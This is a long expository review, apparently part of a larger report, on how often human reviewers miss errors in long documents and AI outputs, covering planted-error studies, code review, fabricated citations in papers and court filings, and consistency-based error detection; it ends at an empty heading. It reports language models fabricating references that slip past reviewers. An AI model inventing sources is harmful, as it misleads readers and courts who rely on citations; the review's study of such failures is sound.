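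Many readers hadn't really done what the researchers asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30 percent described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Others said they had looked for the study's conclusions or compared the treatment groups. That is a normal and sensible way to learn what a study found, but it doesn't include the subtraction needed to find discrepancies.

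A program can do the subtraction and check whether each percentage corresponds to a whole number of patients. For errors of this kind, an internal consistency check would catch much of what human readers miss.

But the 95 percent figure probably exaggerates how much readers miss in a typical report. Cole and colleagues chose this paper because it contained so many discrepancies and had survived peer review, published criticism and a second statistical review. Several readers had therefore already missed its errors, or at least not been persuaded by them. On the other hand, the participants knew to look for contradictions, while ordinary readers get no such hint.

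### Clinicians who check AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained a serious error. At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

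Two of the four errors were a misspelt medicine name and outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. In the other two, the draft failed to recognise an emergency. One patient had signs of a blood clot. The other, a child, had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this error. The advice may have been reasonable for a child with a stomach virus, so a physician had to go back to the parent's message and make the diagnosis independently to see the problem.

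The physicians missed these errors in short messages, so a document doesn't have to be long for a reviewer to miss an error. But they also had 18 drafts to review, and most were fine. In that respect the exercise resembles reviewing a long report, where there are many correct passages for every wrong one.

Clinicians have done much better with some other drafts. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which may explain part of the difference from Biro's experiment. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to catch. AI reviewers have the same weakness. Of the 100 errors Litvak planted, the seven that every system missed were all omissions.

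Radiologists also recorded a large number of planted errors in *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark of radiology reports. Two of four radiologists read each report without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted in it. The average number of errors they recorded rose with the number planted:

| Errors planted in the report | Errors recorded per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
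| 5–7 | 4.2 |

If the number of planted errors averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 6 in the last three rows, the radiologists recorded 87, 77 and 70 percent as many errors as the researchers had planted. These percentages don't measure recall, because a radiologist could record an error that nobody had planted, or split one planted error into two. Still, the decline suggests that reviewers leave a larger share of errors unrecorded when a document contains many. Overall, the radiologists did far better than the BMJ's reviewers, perhaps because their only task was to list errors and they knew this type of document well.

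The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. Experts in planted-error experiments may therefore pass over some errors because they seem trivial, and the researchers will count those errors as missed.

The pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) compared radiologists' finished reports with and without simulated AI drafts. With the drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, although one of the three radiologists was slower. The average number of clinically significant errors fell from 0.38 to 0.27, but that difference could easily be chance, and a study this small can't rule out a moderate increase in errors either.

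AI-written mathematics is closer to the long, dense outputs that worry people most. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes 16 AI-written proofs for problems from mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and the referees recorded 24 distinct errors in 13 of the proofs. Nobody had planted the errors, so we don't know how many more errors the referees missed, or whether the three proofs they passed are correct.

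### Moving the same bug to the end

None of these experiments lengthened a document while keeping the planted error the same, so none directly tests whether length causes misses. Comparing the studies doesn't help much. Physicians missed at least 65 percent of the errors in short messages, BMJ reviewers missed about 70 percent in full papers, and the readers of the heart study missed 95 percent in a handful of tables and figures, but the errors, readers and instructions differed too much for any effect of length to show. Tufano and colleagues' comparison of longer and shorter programs had the same problem.

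In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran a more careful experiment on a related question, keeping the code and its bugs the same and changing only where the bugs appeared. Each of 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, which the participants didn't know about in advance. The researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

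One bug was in a function that set customers' discounts. According to its description, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program wrongly add a surcharge to British orders.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
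| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position clearly mattered for the discount bug. The difference for the missing "break" goes the same way but could be chance. The paper's summary gives the discount bug result as 64 percent lower odds. Odds are the number who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean participants were 64 percent less likely to find it. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them thought position had made no difference to whether they found each bug.

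These results give some reason to expect lower recall in longer documents, because a longer document has more passages that a reader reaches late. But the code in this experiment was only about 250 lines long. Reviewers might neglect the last file of a five-file change about as much as the last file of a 50-file change, in which case recall would not keep falling as length increases.

Records from real projects cover much larger changes. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 proposed code changes from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it, a loose measure that more than half of all files met. The share rose from 56.7 percent for files that reviewers saw first to 61.5 percent for files in 30th place. The difference is small and may not come from inattention. Review tools usually list files alphabetically,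 so later files may differ in content from earlier ones.

Reviewers were also less likely to comment on any given file in a larger change. Each additional file reduced the odds of a comment by about 8.7 percent. If that rate holds steady, going from five files to 15 multiplies the odds by 0.913^10, or about 0.40. But the rate of latent bugs was lowest for changes of about ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context, which fits the possibility that some extra length helps. Large changes may also contain riskier code to begin with, and these records can't separate that from the effect of reviewing.

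Files that received more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The comments may still have been useful, since reviewers may comment most on difficult files, but this result means we can't treat a fall in comments as a fall in recall.

### Time for each claim

One reason to expect more misses in a longer document is that the reviewer has less time for each claim. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical model of checking that makes this more precise. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

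s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.

We can extend the formula to study length, which Lijo doesn't do, by assuming that κ grows in proportion to the document. Suppose an expert needs an average of 60 minutes to find a particular error in the 3,000-word pump report, and spends 60 minutes reading. The chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. In a 12,000-word report, κ would be 240 minutes, and the chance after an hour's reading would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. Four hours of reading would bring it back to 63 percent. On these assumptions, a longer document doesn't lower the chance of finding the error if reading time increases in proportion.

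A sensible reviewer may still decide not to keep up. Lijo's model includes a worker who checks for whatever time minimises the total cost, including the cost of errors that escape. If c is the cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one that the worker finds, both in minutes, the share of drafts that go out with an error is

κ / (c − R),

provided that drafts contain errors more often than this to begin with. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the share is 0.85 percent. For a document four times as long, κ would be 20, and the share would rise to 3.4 percent. If one draft in ten contains an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes for the short document and 22 minutes for the long one. The worker spends less than twice as long on four times as much text, because each error has become more expensive to find. More errors would escape even though the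 worker has made no mistake about the risks.

The evidence from real readers is weaker than this reasoning might suggest. In the study by Cole and colleagues, people who spent longer found more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, time spent on the review had no detectable relationship with finding either bug. Participants in both studies chose how long to read, and a slow reader may be careful or confused. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to give some reviewers one hour and others four, which neither study did.

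### Errors that depend on distant passages

Even with enough time to check every claim, a reviewer can miss an error that shows only when two distant passages are compared. The number of pairs of claims that could contradict each other grows faster than the document. The 150 claims in the pump report make 150 × 149 / 2, or 11,175, pairs. A report with 300 claims has 44,850, about four times as many. Most pairs are unrelated and don't need to be compared, but the reviewer has to remember enough of the report to recognise the ones that do.

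In an experiment cited by Fregnan and colleagues, Baum and colleagues measured developers' working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Developers with more of it were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code, but working memory was only weakly associated with finding other kinds. This is some evidence that scattered errors make special demands on a reader's memory. It doesn't show how quickly recall falls as the relevant passages move further apart, because that would require varying the distance between the two halves of the same error.

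The position effect in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues must have another cause, because they made sure that the first and last files were unconnected, and each bug was visible within a single function. Fatigue is one possibility. Participants who found one bug were about as likely as the others to find the second, so the results don't support the idea that people stopped once they had found something, as some of the BMJ's reviewers may have done.

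### Trust that builds up

A reader who has checked 40 correct claims may check the next one less carefully. Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the physicians, since most of the drafts they saw were sound. In a survey after the exercise, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance. But every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts, so the experiment couldn't test whether a long run of sound drafts had made them less careful.

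In Lijo's model, misplaced trust could lead a worker to miss most errors. In the earlier example, one draft in ten contains an error and the best checking time is 12 minutes. A worker who believes the rate is one in a hundred would check for less than a minute and find about 15 percent of the errors, while a worker who knows the true rate would find about 92 percent.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. Lijo gave the model explicit costs to weigh and notes that its behaviour is not direct evidence about people.

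Experimental evidence suggests that people read the same text less critically when they like its conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the science editors' association EASE, describes a study in which Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 journal reviewers one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower, although the methods were identical.

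That experiment changed the paper's conclusion, whereas trust in a long report might come from the number of correct passages before an error. Researchers could test this by slightly changing the physicians' exercise so that everyone gets the same four faulty drafts, mixed with four correct ones for half of the physicians and with 40 for the rest. If the second group missed more errors even with unlimited time, that would be good evidence that correct text makes later errors harder to catch.

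## Errors found later in work that experts had approved

Planted-error experiments measure the share of known errors that reviewers miss, but not how many errors remain in real work after experts have approved it. Researchers can look for these remaining errors by searching approved work again with a stronger method and having people confirm what it finds. McAleese and colleagues did this on a small scale with answers that contractors had rated flawless.

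A count of this kind is a minimum, because it leaves out every error that the second search also misses. Of the current systems that Litvak tested on 100 planted errors, the best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, and nobody would have known about those seven if they had occurred naturally.

The count can't show what share of the errors the original reviewers caught either. Authors usually correct the errors that reviewers catch, so the ones left in a published paper are mostly those the reviewers missed. A paper with five remaining errors may have started with six or fifty. Some of the five may even have been introduced after the review, because authors often revise a paper between acceptance and publication.

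### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, then made a second pass to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers.

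Errors flagged by a model are weak evidence until someone confirms them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B reported "clear errors" in over 90 percent of the articles from six journals, a rate that reflects the model's over-reporting more than the quality of the articles. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers in their study and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent. Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong.

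The researchers judged 86 of the 263 mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change some results, alter how readers interpret them, or seriously confuse a typical reader. The average of 1.4 per paper isn't typical of published papers, because the researchers chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake. Across the full set, the checker flagged at least one such mistake in 24 percent of ICLR papers, 31 percent of NeurIPS papers and 36 percent of TMLR papers. It rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, but the researchers agreed on only 62 of those.

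In one of the worst examples, a paper claimed to prove that its method always gives different graphs different representations, but the researchers constructed two different graphs to which it gives the same representation. In another, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. In a much less serious example, a paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Like the pump count in the earlier example, this is a contradiction between parts, and a conference reviewer might not think it worth reporting.

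To estimate how much the checker missed, the team planted six mistakes in each of 15 copies of their own papers, 90 in total. The checker found 60 percent of them on average over three runs. It did best on mathematics, at 67 percent, and worst on cross-references, at 54 percent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

The calculation assumes that the confirmation rate in the 60 papers holds for all 2,500 and that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The second assumption is doubtful because the authors and reviewers had already missed the real mistakes. If those are harder to find, 6.5 is too low. But the people who confirmed the flags could read the checker's reasoning, which may have persuaded them of some mistakes that weren't there.

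The average number of possible mistakes the checker flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the researchers gave the checker only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't seem to explain all of the increase. They didn't test whether reviewers miss a larger share of the mistakes in longer papers.

### When people had already looked for errors

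Conference reviewers have to judge a paper's importance and originality as well as its correctness. Two smaller projects looked for errors in work that people had already checked specifically for errors.

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into a language a computer can check, and then reviewed the translations. Three later rounds of AI audits still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the audits found that the published paper itself had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and a specialist may have supplied them without noticing. The team checked the findings by hand and corrected the dataset, and no further mistranslations have come to light since its release.

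The other project concerned a benchmark of questions paired with database queries. A team called Arcwise had examined it by hand and identified 161 faulty examples. According to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), an AI agent found 228, or 41.6 percent more, all confirmed by hand. These included 85.7 percent of Arcwise's examples and about 90 new ones. The agent missed about 23 that Arcwise had found, so a stronger search doesn't necessarily find everything that a weaker one does.

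### Errors that authors admitted

Researchers can also start with errors that authors have acknowledged and test whether a model would have found them. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 such errors from 83 papers for a benchmark called SPOT. Their sources were comments on PubPeer, a site where readers criticise published papers, and authors' withdrawal notices for preprints. Of the errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The papers averaged about 13,000 tokens, so they are a better guide to long documents than the short programs in OpenAI's experiment.

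The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors. Later models seem to have done much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and as part of their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). PAT divides a paper into sections by theme, gives more computation to the harder ones, and sends each to a reviewing agent that can also see the whole paper.

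| System | Errors in the test | Found | How a match counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, average of single attempts | All 91 | 21.1% | Same location and same error |
| o3, at least once in four attempts | 37 in equations and proofs | 62.6% | Same location and same error |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single attempt | 29 in mathematics and computer science proofs and equations | 55.2% | Logically equivalent description |
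| PAT | The same 29 | 89.7% | Logically equivalent description |

The rise from 21.1 to 89.7 percent exaggerates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader and left out the duplicated images, which made up over a quarter of SPOT and which o3 never found. The second row shows that o3 was already far better at mathematical errors than its overall score suggests. A fair comparison is between the last two rows, where PAT found 26 of the 29 errors and Gemini alone found 16, but Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms came with the ten additional errors PAT found.

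Only 6.1 percent of o3's flags matched an error listed in SPOT, or about 15 unmatched flags for every match. Son and colleagues count all the unmatched flags as false alarms, and say their case studies suggest that real errors outside their list are very unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Bianchi and colleagues, who confirmed more than four mistakes per paper in their sample, while SPOT lists only one for most papers. The two sets cover different fields, and many of the mistakes Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were minor, but some of o3's unmatched flags may still have been correct.

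SPOT also favours errors that are easy to agree on. It includes only errors that are visible in the paper itself, tied to a specific place and admitted by the author. This leaves out most omissions and every error that an author disputed or nobody noticed. MathErrataBench, which the *K2-Horizon* (2026) team is building, uses corrections that authors made in later versions of their own preprints, which should capture errors too small for a retraction.

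Authors also miss errors in their own papers, despite being experts on them. Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35 percent said PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a theory conference, 12 percent of the 124 respondents said the same. One respondent described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, so the respondents are a minority and may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

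### References to works that don't exist

Language models sometimes fabricate references. These are among the easiest errors that survive review to count, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, while deciding whether a proof is wrong often takes an expert.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers at three conferences on language technology. A program compared the cited titles with databases and found possible fabrications in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed at least one fabrication in 295, or 1.65 percent of all the papers. Most of the false alarms came from errors in reading the PDFs and matching the titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a similar study of computing education research, confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 suspicious references.

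Other counts cover AI and security conferences. *GhostCite* (2026) examined papers from 2020 to 2025, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked the final versions of accepted papers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned most of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

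| Source of the count | Papers searched | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 on language technology, 2024–2025 | 295 (1.65%) with a confirmed fabrication |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 on AI and security, 2020–2025 | 604 (1.07%) with an invalid or fabricated reference |
| GPTZero, in The Decoder | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 51 (1.05%) with a confirmed fabrication |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% with at least two likely fabrications |

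The last two rows give very different rates for the same NeurIPS conference. Russinovich and colleagues also counted real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists, and they report likely fabrications rather than confirmed ones. The true rate depends on whether a real title with invented authors counts as a fabricated reference.

Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The authors did not necessarily get all the faulty entries from a language model, because people also copy them from search engines and reference managers.

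*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 of the fabricated references from NeurIPS and reports that three to five reviewers had examined each paper that contained them. But the reviewers probably didn't look up every reference. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues cited 39 works, and about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. A reviewer would have to know the literature very well to notice one without looking it up. Authors don't always check references either; 41.5 percent of the 94 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they copied entries without checking them.

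These misses are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers find errors they look for, but they do show that approval doesn't mean someone checked every statement. A program can look for fabricated references cheaply. One of the scans by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents per paper. According to Fortune (2026), ICLR has hired GPTZero to do this during peer review.

Invented references have also got past lawyers and judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York court decided in 2023, a lawyer had filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which neither the lawyer who filed the document nor the trial court noticed that some of the cited cases didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which a Georgia appeals court cancelled in June 2025. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions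 about such fabrications includes only cases where someone noticed the problem, so it can't show what share of fabrications courts miss.

### How closely people review AI-written code

The public record for code includes some information about how it was reviewed. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stores each proposed change, called a pull request, with any reviews and comments.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61 percent and reviews only by other AI agents for 23 percent. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of those written by people, so the low overall figure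 doesn't mean that people pay less attention to changes because an AI wrote them.

In those projects, however, 26 percent of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent of those on people's changes. Even the comments that the researchers classified as human review include brief ones like "thanks".

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, followed 2,135 open-source repositories from prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median code submitted by regular contributors rose 183 percent, from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines per quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

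The table compares changes the projects accepted. It leaves out 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. The last two rows are derived from the paper's monthly counts.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
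| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because changes got larger. People wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, and the average change without detected AI use grew by about two-thirds. The researchers didn't exclude program-generated files or files copied from other projects, so some of the extra lines may come from these. Reviewers have little reason to read such files closely.

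The gap in review rates between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more contributors. The rate was much lower for the 42 high-volume accounts, where people reviewed about half of the accepted changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. But among projects active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44 percent, so much of the decline came from projects that joined the data later.

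The review rate here is near 80 percent, while Duma and colleagues found 30 percent, probably mainly because the two studies count reviews differently. Bodkin and colleagues count a silent approval as a review, while Duma and colleagues count a change without comments as unreviewed. In the AI developers' projects, again excluding the high-volume accounts, people left comments on specific lines in only 20 to 26 percent of accepted changes, and most approvals came without any such comment.

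Fewer comments suggest less scrutiny, but they don't measure missed bugs. A reviewer who reads good code carefully may leave as few comments as one who approves it unread. An AI reviewer may also have raised the obvious problems first, leaving people with less to add. Earlier evidence on whether more active review goes with fewer bugs is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in reviews helped to predict defects after release. But Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later fix. Neither of the two new studies traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, so we don't know whether reviewers now miss more.

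## How agreement between samples is measured on long text and code

Experts miss many errors in work they approve, so it matters whether automatic checks can find them. The most widely studied check compares several answers from the same model. This is easy for a short question, such as who wrote *1984*, because a researcher can ask it five times and count how often each name comes up. But five 3,000-word reports will differ in wording, order and content even if all are correct, so researchers have had to work out what to compare and what counts as agreement.

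### Scoring each claim against the samples

Most of the methods that Bouchard and colleagues compared in 2026 follow four steps:

1. Give the model the original prompt m more times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Split the original answer into units, either sentences or single claims.
3. Score each unit by how well the new answers agree with it.
4. Combine the scores if the user wants one figure for the whole answer.

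The third step usually relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The score for a unit s is an average over the samples,

c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(y_j, s),

where y_j is the j-th sample and η is a number from 0 to 1 for how well that sample agrees with s. The approach goes back to SelfCheckGPT in 2023 and to LUQ, a method for long text that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. LUQ scores sentences in this way, and a variant of it scores single claims.

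The choice of η matters most when samples leave something out. Suppose the pump report correctly mentions that the maker redesigned the type A seal in 2019. One of five new reports also mentions this, and the other four don't mention seals. If η is the probability of entailment (that the sample implies the claim), one sample scores 1 and four score 0, so the claim's average score is 0.2. If η is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, all five samples score 1, so the average is 1.

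An invented detail could get the same scores, 0.2 by entailment and 1.0 by non-contradiction, if one other report happened to repeat it and the rest didn't mention the subject. Entailment therefore tends to flag true but optional details as errors, while non-contradiction tends to miss invented ones.

LUQ divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which leaves out the "neither" category. But when a sample doesn't mention the subject, both probabilities are close to zero, so the score depends on noise. Probabilities of 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction give a score of 0.67, and swapping them gives 0.33.

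Agreement between samples is harder to measure on long outputs because samples answering a short question all address the same point, while in a long answer the model chooses what to include. In the biographies that GPT-4o wrote for Bouchard and colleagues, each answer had about 24 claims, and 11 answers about the same person contained roughly 66 distinct claims in total, so each distinct claim appeared in only about four of the 11 answers on average. These biographies were under 100 words long, and a 3,000-word report offers many more choices. But a longer answer may also cover more of what the model knows about a subject, so the overlap between samples doesn't have to shrink as answers grow.

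Entailment identified wrong claims better than non-contradiction did for all five models and both sets of questions that Bouchard and colleagues used. For GPT-4o's biographies, the AUROC was 0.72 with entailment and 0.63 with non-contradiction. A claim that the other samples left out was more likely to be wrong, perhaps because models tend to repeat well-learned facts. But when the researchers averaged the scores to rank whole answers about science and geography, non-contradiction tracked accuracy better for every model. Filtering whole documents may therefore require a different formula from flagging single claims.

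### Matching, questions and graphs

NLI models work less well when one of the two texts is long. A version of LUQ gets round this by splitting the samples as well and comparing each sentence only with its closest match in each sample. The score becomes

c(s) = (1/m) Σ max η(s′, s),

where the maximum is over all the units s′ in sample y_j. But someone has to compare every unit with every other to find the closest matches, and Bouchard and colleagues tested this method only on sentences because it would have been too expensive for claims.

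Farquhar and colleagues deal with omissions differently in the long-form version of semantic entropy. A model turns each claim into a question, and the original model answers that question several times without seeing its earlier text. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the question is when the maker redesigned the seal. If all five answers give 2019, the entropy is 0. If three give 2019, one gives 2017 and one gives 2021, it is about 0.95. Every sample now has to address the claim, so a true detail no longer gets a low score just because most reports leave it out.

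The weakness is that some questions have several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. One could ask what her profession was, but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so the answers can disagree without any being wrong. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but reveals the expected answer.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) collect the distinct claims from all the answers and build a graph that links each claim to every answer that implies it. Counting a claim's links gives the same ranking as averaged entailment, so any extra information has to come from the rest of the graph. One measure that uses the rest of the graph, closeness centrality, divides the smallest possible total distance from a claim to everything else in the graph by the actual total.

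For example, suppose three answers contain these claims:

- answer 1: a, b and x
- answer 2: a and b
- answer 3: a and z

Claims x and z each appear in one answer, so they get the same entailment score. But the answer containing x also has two claims that other answers support, while the answer containing z has only one. The total distance is 15 for x and 17 for z. Dividing the minimum, 9, by these totals gives scores of 0.60 for x and 0.53 for z. A claim therefore scores higher when the answer that contains it has more in common with the others.

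The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table applies Bouchard and colleagues' formulas for computation to the 150 claims in the pump report, with five samples and one question per claim. It extends the formulas to claim matching and assumes that the samples contain three times as many distinct claims as the original, about the ratio Bouchard and colleagues found in short answers.

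| Method | Comparisons between texts | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged entailment | 750 | 6 |
| Matched claims | 112,500 | 11 |
| Questions about each claim | 750 | 1,051 |
| Graph | about 2,250 | 16 |

Some calls take more compute than others. A question about one claim needs only a short answer, while each new sample of the pump report requires writing another 3,000 words and running another script.

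### How well the methods find wrong claims

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For each request, each model wrote one answer to check and ten samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared every claim with the Wikipedia article on its subject and rated 21 to 35 percent of them wrong, depending on the model and the set of requests.

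The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best variant of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The graph methods were never more than 0.01 ahead of entailment, and that lead may partly come from picking the best of more variants. Simple averaging therefore seems better. It also needs few samples. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

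The question-based method did badly, though Farquhar and colleagues got better results with it. They split answers into larger pieces with several facts each, which makes it easier to write a question with only one correct answer.

About 72 percent of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct. When the researchers removed the half with the lowest scores, about 90 percent of the remaining claims were correct. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 wrong ones and 27 of the 72 correct ones, a recall of 82 percent and a false alarm rate of 37.5 percent. At the same rates, a check of the pump report would flag five of the six errors and 54 correct claims, so the expert would have to read more than a third of the report's claims to see those five errors.

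The answers in this study, however, averaged only between 80 and 156 words. Researchers call answers of this length "long-form" to distinguish them from answers of a few words, but the pump report is at least 19 times as long.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, adapted uncertainty estimation methods designed for short answers to long ones. They tried three ways of scoring a claim. Suppose the prompt is "Who is George Orwell?" and the claim is that Orwell was born in 1903. The simplest way is to score the claim as an answer to the original prompt. The second is to write a new question, such as "When was George Orwell born?", and score the claim as an answer to that. The third is to have the model answer the new question itself. If the model's answer disagrees with the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.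 Otherwise, the method scores the model's answer.

Fresh answers generally worked best and the original prompt worst. Averaging over five questions per claim was nearly always better than using one. These findings are compatible with the poor results for questions in the study by Bouchard and colleagues, because Bakman and colleagues compared ways of adapting short-answer methods and didn't include averaged entailment on the full text.

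Even with these adaptations, the methods did noticeably worse on long text than on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Bakman and colleagues measured this with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the most suspicious answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it removes every wrong answer first. The best single method scored 0.77 or 0.78 on TriviaQA, depending on the model. Length may explain some of the drop, but the subjects and the way of judging correctness also changed. The long-text test was also small, with 50 prompts from each of two collections.

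They also found that a cutoff set on one kind of question can work poorly on another. They set each method's cutoff on one set of questions to reach a target recall, then measured recall on another set. For one consistency method with the model Llama 3 8B, recall missed the target by an average of four percentage points when both sets were trivia questions, and by 19 points when they set the cutoff on maths problems. Bouchard and colleagues found that cutoffs transferred well between biographies and science, but those are both encyclopaedic subjects. An organisation that sets its cutoff on market summaries and then checks engineering reports could catch far fewer errors than it expects.

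### When one error leads to others

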